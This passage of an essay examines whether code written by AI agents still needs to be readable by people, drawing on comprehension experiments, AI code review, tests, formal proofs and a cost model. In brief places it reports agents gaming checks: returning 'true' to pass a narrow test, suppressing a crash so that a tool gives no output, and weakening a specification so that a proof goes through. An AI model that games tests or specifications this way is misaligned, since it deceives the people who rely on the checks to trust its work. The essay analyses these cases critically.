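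In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) mentions that some practitioners also argue that understanding is often unnecessary, because managers have always had to trust their team members.

Handing the repair to an agent works well if everyone can see the failure and a test can confirm that it's gone. It's riskier if the repair only hides the problem, as when Claude stopped Vendetect from crashing but left it producing no output. The comparison with managers is also imperfect, because managers who can't read the code rely on programmers who can, and can question them when something fails. If nobody understands the code, managers can question only the model.

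### Catching an author who is wrong

Code can be wrong because its author, whether human or AI, misunderstood the request or took a shortcut, as the agents on McCarthy's team did when they returned "true" to pass a narrow test. To catch either problem, a reviewer has to work out what the code does and compare it with what the owner wants.

People are only moderately good at finding errors in unfamiliar code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in short Java functions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked 35 students, academics and developers to find them. In functions they had never seen, the participants found 66.9% of the errors, and 12.7% of the places they marked as errors were correct code. Real code review is harder, since these participants knew that there were errors and had a description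 of what each function should do.

Reviewers also have to keep up with agents, which the practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* say produce changes faster, and in larger pieces, than people can properly inspect. An AI reviewer can keep up, so the case for human review depends on what people catch that a second model misses.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements, while people's comments also dealt with testing, understanding the change and passing on knowledge. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for people's suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code.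 These results don't show whether AI or human reviewers catch more serious mistakes, because developers may ignore good advice and follow bad advice. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier research in which automated review handled simple changes more reliably than changes that depend on the wider codebase, though current models may handle the latter better.

A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. If the request is only that "members get free delivery", both models may well agree that this includes express parcels, while someone who works at the shop would probably object. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns of shared mistakes where the code's author and reviewer rely on related models, training data or prompts. Its data couldn't show whether this happens, because they didn't include which models were involved or which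 defects the code really had. The paper proposes planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related one and an independent one. Until someone does this, it's hard to know how much protection a second model gives.

That person still needs to be able to read the code. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argues that programmers learn to recognise bad code by repairing their own mistakes, often months or years after making them. People who leave both writing and reading code to AI would never learn to do this, so companies could eventually run out of competent reviewers.

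Experiments on learning give this some support. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and hadn't finished the task significantly faster. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this with an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, where access to an assistant raised later unaided scores. In both experiments, people who used AI to explain things tended to do better than people who had it do the work. However, participants chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

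### Depending on a model supplier

If only a model can work on a company's code, the company depends on whoever sells the model. The supplier could raise its prices, withdraw the model or have an outage while the company's website is down. Some work is also too confidential to send to an outside service.

The company can usually switch to another model, or run one on its own computers, as Oertel and colleagues did to protect data. Relying on people carries a similar risk. If only one programmer understands the delivery code, the shop is in trouble when that programmer leaves.

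How easily a company can switch AI models depends partly on its code. As with rare programming languages, code that only the most capable model can interpret would make the company dependent on that model, even if people no longer read code at all.

There is little direct evidence on what happens when people lose access to the model. The closest is an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. Half used an agent running GPT-4.1, which edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards, all the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own program with only the chatbot to help, which few of them had expected.

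The students who had lost their agent did about as well as the others. After adjusting for background knowledge, their scores were about 4 percentage points higher, but the true difference could be anywhere from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers estimated that two effects cancelled out. The agent had left its users with a more complete program, which raised their scores by about 18 points, but they understood it less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the overall result because they rely on correlations between the students' scores.

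So a short outage may do little harm if the program is small and well made. But the students' JavaScript files averaged only about 100 lines, and a company that had to take over a large system without its agent would probably suffer much more from not understanding the code.

### Programming as theory building

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the real world each piece of code corresponds to, why the code is the way it is, and how best to fit in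 a new demand.

Suppose the shop lets customers collect parcels from a locker and must decide whether to charge members for it. Members get ordinary delivery free because the shop pays its courier a flat yearly fee for ordinary parcels. The locker company charges for every parcel, as the courier does for express ones, so collecting from a locker is more like express delivery. A reader could not learn this from `delivery_charge`. Naur thought that every change depends on seeing such similarities between situations in the world, and that no set of rules could capture them.

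His main example is a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, written discussions of the design and advice from the original group. But in several major proposals they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

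Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory disbands, even if computers still run the program. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from the documentation alone.

Naur based this on his own and other people's experience and gave no measurements. Agents now routinely make working changes to programs whose authors they can't consult, which suggests that code and documents convey more than he thought. But he also cared whether a change fits the design. Gemini 3 Pro's fix for Django passed every test but repeated a solution that the developers had rejected. It resembles what the second group proposed for the compiler.

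Naur advised new teams to discard the text of a dead program and solve the problem afresh, rather than try to revive it. The team would gain a theory of the program by doing that work. His advice may therefore not extend to code that people never read and simply regenerate, even though models make starting again far easier than it was in 1985. If an agent does the work, the people may end up with a new program and no more understanding than before.

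It's less clear whether a model could hold the theory in their place. Naur thought it had to be in people's minds because rules can't express it, but language models don't work from explicit rules either. In practice, an agent usually has to rebuild the theory from text in each session, but the shop may never have written down how it pays its courier.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Storey builds on Naur's idea and distinguishes three kinds of debt by where they accumulate:

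- Technical debt is in the code. The shop's three copies of `delivery_charge` are an example.
- Cognitive debt is in people, and grows as a team loses its shared understanding of its software. The shop has some if nobody remembers that the program for the accountants drops the cents.
- Intent debt is in the records, such as documents and tests, when they leave out the goals, limits and reasons behind the software. The shop has some if no record explains why members pay for express delivery.

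Code quality can improve while the team's understanding of the code gets worse. For example, an agent may write tidy code with a high CodeHealth score that nobody on the team understands. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) points out that tests and analysis tools can't detect this, because the problem is what developers don't know about their own system.

Storey observed teams of students building software products in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, one team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code and rushed work, but when Storey talked to them, none could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. She concluded that the team was stuck because of cognitive and intent debt.

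This story is about a single team, and Storey acknowledges that its code may also have been messy, so we can't tell from it which debt did more harm. Her warning signs don't settle the question either, since developers may be afraid to change a program because they don't understand it or because it's badly built, and often both are true. Her view that cognitive and intent debt may now matter more than technical debt is plausible, but nobody has yet measured all three in the same projects.

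She also accepts that cognitive debt is sometimes sensible. Her students were right to want quick feedback on their ideas, and most of those ideas presumably didn't need software that would last for years. Practitioners disagree about intent debt too. Some see no point in recording how a team reached its decisions because people can reconstruct what they need later, though they can't reconstruct a reason that nobody wrote down.

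### What developers think

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also asked their 118 practitioners whether readability is important, and 81% agreed. The most common reasons for working on it were lower maintenance costs (90%) and easier debugging (87%). Deadlines were the most common obstacle (79%).

Such a survey records what people believe about their work. Nobody compared programs, so it can't show whether readable ones fail less often or cost less. The answers also date from June 2024, when few developers had worked with an agent that could finish a task alone. People who have to read code every day will naturally want it to be readable, but their preference isn't evidence of whether they will still have to read it.

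The respondents weren't especially worried about AI-written code. While 39% found it more readable than human code, 27% found it less readable and 34% saw little difference. To check this, the researchers had Atlassian's agent, HULA, redo 144 tasks that the company's developers had already completed. HULA ran on GPT-4, now a very old model, and received no human feedback. On eight automatic measures, the generated and human code differed little or not at all. The largest difference was in length. When a generated file was paired at random with a human one, the generated file was longer 23 percentage points more often than it was shorter.

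The generated code was therefore similar in size and structure, but it may still have been harder to understand. All eight measures are based on counts of things such as lines, decisions, comments and symbols, and none covers whether a name makes sense.

### How well do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

Experiments can test directly how well people understand code. In Oertel's study, each participant wrote one function alone and another with the help of Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, in a chat window. After the functions had passed the researchers' tests, the researchers planted errors in both and asked the participant to find them. Participants didn't know about this task when they wrote the functions.

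| | Own code | Code made with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved the participants ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, but they missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own. They still knew the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen, so writing prompts and checking the answers does teach people something. Those who relied most on generated code and copied the task description into their prompts understood the result least.

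Memory explains some of this. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. The tasks were tiny, and participants looked for the errors soon afterwards. The gap might be wider in a large system, but it might also shrink over the years as people forget their own code.

Balepur and colleagues tested an agent instead of a chat window and found larger differences. The students answered questions about their own code before extending their games.

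| Question | Students with the agent | Students with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent's users could barely recognise their own programs. That matters little, since they could always look at the code. The third row is more worrying, because the students had the code in front of them and still often misjudged its purpose. In the last row, the two groups did equally well. The researchers suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how a program behaves. The agent's users also had more to remember, because their programs averaged 125 lines of JavaScript,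 against 83 for the other group.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without and then with the assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but they didn't understand the application significantly better than before. Their first session with the same code should have taught them something, so Copilot may have cancelled out that benefit. The students who understood the code best looked back at what they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others.

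How people use AI therefore seems to matter a good deal, and some tools help them understand the code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that programmers correctly answered 90.2% of questions about newly generated code when a tool called Ivie attached short explanations to it, compared with 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot.

These experiments used models that are now old or small. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also leave people with less to do, so there's no obvious reason to expect them to understand more.

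People seem to notice when they understand less. In both Oertel's and Balepur's experiments, participants who rated their understanding higher also tended to do better when tested. This is somewhat reassuring, because Storey fears that cognitive debt builds up unseen. But noticing what a whole team has forgotten about a large system may be harder than noticing gaps in one's own understanding of a 125-line game. The students who used the agent also said they would want to use it again, despite knowing about the problem.

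### Every line, the interfaces or only the behaviour?

None of the four arguments requires anyone to know every line. Storey points out that no single developer ever understood the whole of a large system, and that teams have always relied on knowledge shared among many people. In an earlier blog post, Storey (2026) was stricter about new code, suggesting that a team might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before its release. That rule would limit agents to the speed at which people can read. Lamb is less strict and would accept a system made of understandable pieces with clear boundaries, so that people can look more closely wherever they need to.

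Someone has to know what the code is meant to do, because a reviewer who doesn't know can't tell whether it's right. Knowing this doesn't require programming skills. *I still care about the code* argues that people also need to understand at least the test code, which records much of the intended behaviour in a form that a computer can check.

The next thing to understand is the interfaces, which define what one part of a program needs from another and what it must do in return. For example, the accountants' program needs whole euros, and `delivery_charge` must raise an error for a negative weight. Someone who knows this can guess what a change might break and has a good idea where to look when the program fails. Interfaces are also where agents' changes caused trouble for later work in CodeThread.

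Understanding individual lines of code matters most when a mistake would be serious and the tests are unlikely to catch it. Ewerlöf lists health care, finance and aviation among fields with little tolerance for risk, but sees no strict need to read the code of personal tools, prototypes or throwaway scripts. Someone who knows only the interfaces can easily miss errors like those Oertel and colleagues planted, such as a number that was off by one.

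No experiment has yet compared teams that stop at different levels, so it isn't clear how much safety each level adds. Readable code at least makes it easier for people to go down a level when they need to. One student in Balepur's experiment found that the agent's comments showed her where to add new features, but the whole program was still much harder for her to understand because she had never fully reviewed the code.

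## Can explanations, tests or proofs replace reading the code?

A model can explain hard-to-read code when somebody needs to understand it, so the code may not stay hard to read. Someone who only wants to know whether the code works may learn more from tests, a proof or a second model than from reading it.

### Explanations on demand

In *The last reader*, Ward (2026) imagines a senior engineer's last code review. From Monday, everyone at the company will stop reading code and judge only the finished features and their automated test results. The last pull request works and passes its tests, but the engineer can't follow its strange names and dense logic. The engineer could ask Claude what the code does.

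A model can describe code, rename its identifiers or rewrite it. If the results are good enough, a team could leave code hard to read until someone needs it, and then make only that part readable. But this depends on somebody having written clear names elsewhere. The meaning of the settings isn't clear from `f` itself, so the model would have to look at the code that uses it. A line such as `f(parcel.grams, customer.is_member, order.express)` would give the model all the information it needs. If that code also uses single letters, the meaning may be lost.

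Rewritten code is easier to check than an English description of the code. A computer can run `f` and the rewritten function on every weight from 1 to 100,000 grams with all four combinations of the two options, and compare the 400,000 pairs of results in about a second. It can't check a description that way, so a reader who doesn't understand the code has to trust the description.

Trusting a model's explanation seems mostly justified for very small pieces of code. In the pilot study by van de Wetering and colleagues, ChatGPT and Copilot explained nearly all the confusing idioms correctly. Trusting explanations of larger pieces is riskier, since missing or misleading names also make a model's summaries worse. There is some evidence that explanations help people. Programmers who used Ivie, for example, scored higher, but they were answering questions about newly generated code. Nobody seems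 to have measured whether a current model's explanation lets people repair or extend dense, unfamiliar code as well as they could if the code had been clear from the start.

### Tests

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here are two versions of the shop's basic charge:

```python
def charge_a(weight_grams):
    return 5 if weight_grams <= 2000 else 9

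def charge_b(weight_grams):
    return 5 if weight_grams < 2000 else 9
```

Suppose the tests check that a 500-gram parcel costs 5 euros and a 3,000-gram parcel costs 9. Both versions pass, but a parcel of exactly 2,000 grams costs 5 euros in the first and 9 in the second.

Adding tests helps only if one of them uses the right input. If a program picked 1,000 random weights between 1 and 30,000 grams, the chance that at least one was exactly 2,000 would be

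1 − (29,999 / 30,000)^1,000 ≈ 3.3%.

A tester who knows where the price changes would try 2,000 straight away. Someone reading the code would at least see that there is a boundary, but could easily overlook the missing equals sign. Oertel's participants missed a third of the planted errors in code they had never seen, so reading isn't a perfect standard for judging tests.

Tests also need a correct answer to check against. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, mostly avoids this need by looking for crashes, which are almost always faults whatever the program is for. It would not catch a parcel that costs 4 euros too much. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with mistakes of this kind, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work but rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic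 tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. But a model can find a broken rule only if it can work out the rule, and the shop's rule about 2,000 grams may exist only in the code or in someone's head.

### Does tested code need to look familiar?

Mechanical Orchard's *Maintainable for whom?* asks whether unreadable code would be a problem if it were demonstrably correct. The company replaces old software systems for customers, so it has a commercial interest in what they accept as good code.

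Mechanical Orchard gives three reasons why people want idiomatic code. Models often leave a program unfinished, and a developer has to step in. People don't trust what a machine wrote unless they can see it. Some organisations also want to hand the code over to teams that work without AI. Mechanical Orchard calls these reasons social and practical rather than technical. It thinks being able to change the code safely matters more than whether the code looks familiar, if thorough tests, including comparisons with real data, show that the code behaves correctly.

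The argument is strongest for modernisation, because the old system can supply the expected answers. The shop could run last year's orders through both systems and compare every delivery charge. Those answers don't come from the model that wrote the new code, so if the model misunderstood a rule, the charges will differ. But a new feature has no old system to compare it with, and last year's orders may not include a parcel of exactly 2,000 grams.

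Mechanical Orchard admits that tests may miss the intent behind the software, as well as its speed, security and resilience. People still have to investigate failures, and familiar idioms record what has proved safe. Its advice for now is to write code with explicit boundaries, a predictable structure, visible data flow and plenty of tests, which should suit both people and models. This is close to what programmers already call good code, and it wouldn't justify writing `f`. The article makes a reasonable case for judging code by measures such as repair time and how often a team can release it safely, but it offers no data on them.

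### Proofs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Here is one that `f` and `delivery_charge` always agree. Both functions use the weight only to ask whether it is above zero and whether it is at most 2,000, so every whole number falls into one of three ranges. With four settings of the two options, that makes 12 cases:

- If the weight is zero or less, both functions stop with the same error, whatever the options (four cases).
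- If the weight is positive and a member orders ordinary delivery, both return 0 (two cases).
- For every other positive weight and setting, both choose 5 or 9 by weight and double it for express delivery (six cases).

This settles the matter for infinitely many weights, and it is just as valid for a dense function as for a clear one.

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The proof is written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small checking program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing these proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, as it does in Djinnlang. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

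Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C that took experts years to verify. Proofs now take far less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

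The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, each of which passes generated input to a library through a particular entry point. They turned the expectation that nothing crashes into a specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

- They apply to 239 entry points, not to everything the 123 libraries can do.
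- For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).
- The program runs as a single thread, includes all the library code it needs and has a fixed amount of memory.
- The processor and operating system are mathematical models of RISC-V, a processor design, and Linux.

No amount of fuzzing could establish this. Inputs of just 10 bytes come in 256^10 varieties, or about 1.2 × 10^24.

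OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks them. Claude couldn't prove every program it tried, but it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

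A library that wrongly priced every parcel at 500 euros would still satisfy the specification as long as it didn't crash. OpenNET mentions a more informative proof from the same project, which shows that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. But the shop has no published standard for its delivery charges, so someone would have to write one.

These proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the style of the source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Leip points out that proofs about compiled programs also don't rely on the compiler being free of bugs.

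### Who checks the specification?

As with Djinnlang's constraints, a proof can't show that a specification matches what the owner wants. If the shop specified only that the delivery charge must never be negative, the kernel would accept a proof for a function that always returns 0, and the shop would deliver everything free.

An agent may also produce a weak specification by itself. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They describe an example by Cornish and colleagues, who gave a model this deliberately false claim to translate into Lean:

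if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51.

The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the model defined *x* as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition can never hold, so the false claim became provable. To see that the theorem is worthless, a reader has to notice the one symbol that specifies what kind of number *x* is.

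A proof can also be about the wrong program. If an AI model reads the source code and writes a formal description of it, anything the description leaves out is missing from the proof. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how the data store Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for valid syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Running the description and the real program on the same inputs can catch some of these mismatches. Anthropic's proofs reduce the problem by working directly on the compiled program, though they still rely on the formal models of the processor and Linux.

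How often models get specifications right depends on the task and how the specifications are judged. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. Claude Code did better on a programming benchmark, according to a summary on ScienceToStartup. It wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, though only 81.3% passed the benchmark's own scoring. The benchmark's problems came with a description of what the program should do, which a company's old code often lacks.

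In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues showed how people and models can divide the work. They proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, again on the compiled code. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The kernel accepted only proofs of the approved specifications. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves.

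Experts have to be able to read those 26,000 lines, because an error in them could still do damage. There is only one such line for every 250 lines of proof, but that's still a lot of difficult text. A proof saves the most reading when the specification is much shorter than the code. It would save little for a clearly written function like `delivery_charge`, because a complete specification would contain the same conditions and be about as long.

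### Review by other models

A second model can look for mistakes that nobody wrote a test for. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Morgan Lunt, 2026) describes how this works at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Several agents then search the pull request for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

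Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but twice as many merges with a 40% lower revert rate would still mean 20% more reverts in total. The team also releases changes gradually and can switch many of them off, so the figures don't isolate the effect of AI review. They also leave out problems that nobody has noticed, since the team only reverts a change after someone finds a problem.

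Osmani gives figures closer to false-alarm and detection rates. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The company also looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release.

Both figures come from the company that sells the reviewer, and independent ones for current models are hard to find. Engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher than reported. The detection rate was measured on bugs that people and tests had already missed, which are probably harder to find than most. Catching a third of those is useful, but the other two-thirds would still have reached customers.

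The risk that author and reviewer share blind spots matters more than either rate alone. A reviewer that misses 20% of faults would let through a fifth of the author's mistakes if the two erred independently, but it would let through every mistake that comes from a shared misreading. Starting the reviewer in a fresh conversation stops the author's explanation from swaying it, but doesn't change its training. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications written by language models in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures, though the study doesn't show whether a model from another company would have missed the same ones. Tests and proof checkers fail in different ways from a model, provided someone other than the code's author decided what they should check.

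*The End of Code Review*, a paper from June 2026, divides review into finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes, and argues that agents can take over all four for less money. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies that this list omits the reviewer's confusion. When an experienced engineer doesn't understand a change, the change may be too complex, badly divided or unclear in purpose. A model can process almost any code, so it won't get stuck where a person would. On this view, Ward's engineer has already found a problem, and asking Claude for an explanation could hide it.

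Confusing style matters less if nobody will ever read the code again, but someone still has to understand the code's purpose to decide whether the change does what the company wants. Osmani also cites a 2013 Microsoft study that classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% were about defects. Much of the rest dealt with sharing context, teaching and suggesting better approaches. So a model that catches every bug would replace only part of what review used to do.

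### Which changes should a person read?

People can't carefully read everything that agents now write. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, over a year, significant lines per change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%, which together mean about three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell. According to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), review fell behind because the relative speed of reading and writing code changed. Review used to keep up because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it.

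In September 2026, Osmani proposed that every change should still get some review and have an owner who decides whether to release it, but that the owner needn't read every line. The owner would decide how closely to look based on how sensitive that part of the system is and whether the automated checks are good enough. How quickly a team can give up reading code depends on how much effort it takes to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss.

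For the shop, the two costs might look like this:

| Change | Checking it without reading | Undoing a missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| New colour for a button | Cheap: look at the page | Cheap: restore the old colour |
| New price for express delivery | Cheap: test the price on both sides of each boundary | Moderate: refund customers |
| New format for the accountants' figures | Expensive: follow orders all the way to the accounts | Expensive: correct months of accounts |
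| New rule for deleting customer records | Moderate: try it on a copy of the data | Possibly impossible without a backup |

A person should probably read the last two changes closely, while the first hardly needs it. The Claude Code team similarly uses a program to classify each pull request by risk and decide whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

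The proposal is sensible, but it relies on knowing the risk before anyone has read the change. In the table, the new express price looks like a moderate risk. But if the price is 13.50 euros, the accountants' program will drop the 50 cents, which is one of the expensive mistakes. Neither the owner nor an automatic classifier would detect this from the one-line change to `delivery_charge`. A team could estimate how often it misjudges the risk by having people read a random sample of the changes it would otherwise release unread.

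Osmani's point about undoing failures also works in reverse, because a team that lacks the resources for better checks can often reduce the harm from mistakes by releasing a change to a few customers first and keeping a switch that turns it off. That helps with a wrong delivery price, which the shop can correct the same afternoon, but does little for leaked customer data, however quickly the team reacts.

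## When is readable code worth paying for?

A team does the work of cleaning up code once, and benefits a little each time somebody works on that code again. Whether the clean-up is worthwhile therefore depends on how often people will work on the code and how much the clean-up saves each time.

### A simple cost model

The cost of one change, *C*, has three parts:

*C* = *Tp* + *Hw* + *qL*.

The agent uses *T* tokens at a price of *p* each. People spend *H* hours specifying and reviewing the change, and an hour of their time costs *w*. Finally, *q* is the chance that the change causes a serious error, and *L* is the loss if it does. If cleaner code lowers *C* by an amount *s*, a clean-up with a price of *P* pays for itself once the number of later changes, *N*, is large enough that

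*Ns* > *P*.

Suppose a developer would need five hours, at $100 an hour, to clean up the shop's tangled delivery code. The price is then $500. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, but two of them come from measurements. Trivedi and Schmitt found that an agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens on cleaner code. They also put the average for a task on SWE-bench Verified at about 4 million tokens, citing Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, who tested eight models. At $3 per million tokens, each later change would save

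4,000,000 × 0.071 = 284,000 tokens ≈ $0.85.

The shop would need about 590 changes to recover its $500. If the delivery code changes once a week, that takes more than 11 years.

Suppose cleaner code also saves a reviewer ten minutes per change, worth $16.67. The total saving is then $17.52 per change, and the clean-up pays for itself after 29 changes, or less than seven months.

### When the answer flips

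The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Trivedi and Schmitt measured the 35% saving and the 8% increase on the BCEL and Genie tasks.

| Assumption | Saving per change | Changes needed to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% fewer tokens, no human time saved | $0.85 | 590 |
| The same, but tokens cost $8 per million | $2.27 | 220 |
| 35% fewer tokens, no human time saved | $4.20 | 120 |
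| 7.1% fewer tokens, but 90% of them cost a tenth of the price | $0.16 | 3,100 |
| 7.1% fewer tokens and one minute of review | $2.52 | 200 |
| 7.1% fewer tokens and ten minutes of review | $17.52 | 29 |
| 8% *more* tokens, but ten minutes less review | $15.71 | 32 |

Saving human time matters far more than saving tokens. If the shop expects 50 more changes to its delivery code, the clean-up has to save $10 per change to pay for itself. The agent would have to use 83% fewer tokens to save that much on tokens alone. With the 7.1% token saving, it would be enough to also save five and a half minutes of a reviewer's time per change.

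Ten minutes is a plausible guess. If tangled control flow slows reviewers as much as it slowed people in the experiment by Politowski and colleagues, a review that takes 25 minutes in clear code would take 35 in tangled code. But that experiment didn't test reviews of agents' changes, and a reviewer who only glances at a change saves no time.

The fourth row may be closer to a real bill than the first, because much of what an agent sends is stored text billed at a reduced price. Trivedi and Schmitt counted stored and new tokens together, so a 7.1% drop in tokens may not mean a 7.1% drop in cost. Cutting tokens can even raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in the output of an agent's tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to find what was missing.

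A team that mainly wants a smaller token bill should probably look at its choice of model first. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. That difference is more than five times the saving from cleaner code in the example.

### The cost of errors

The last part of the formula, *qL*, could outweigh the others. If cleaner code lowers the chance of a $5,000 mistake by one percentage point, it saves another $50 per change, and the clean-up pays for itself after eight changes.

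Unfortunately, this is also the part we know least about. The mid-sized models that Borg and colleagues tested broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about as many tests on messy code as on clean code. So a team that uses a strong model and tests thoroughly can't assume that cleaning up its code will prevent mistakes.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) suggests how much errors might matter. Herbold simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each. The simulated agents add features and bugs, and every feature or fix adds technical debt, which slows the work until other agents refactor the code. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and 61% of the agent budget went on finding bugs. At realistic speeds of development, the cheapest teams still spent more on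 developers than on agents.

These results depend on the prices Herbold assigned to bugs, so they don't show what real companies lose. But they do suggest that developers would still be reading code. With the most capable and cheapest agents, the simulated developers did best when they spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. In practice, fixing bugs usually means working out what somebody else's code does.

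### Agents make clean-ups cheaper too

Agents make messy code cheaper to clean up, though they may also make it cheaper to maintain. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tested models on large refactoring tasks. GLM-5 completed 36.5% of them at an average cost of $0.24 per attempt, and GPT-5.2 completed 41.2% at $3.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost the most, at $4.77, but completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.2.

Checking the result is therefore likely to cost more than producing it. Suppose an agent cleans up the delivery code for $10 and a developer spends an hour reviewing its work. The cost of the clean-up falls from $500 to $110. It then pays for itself after 130 changes if it saves only tokens, or after seven if it also saves ten minutes of review per change.

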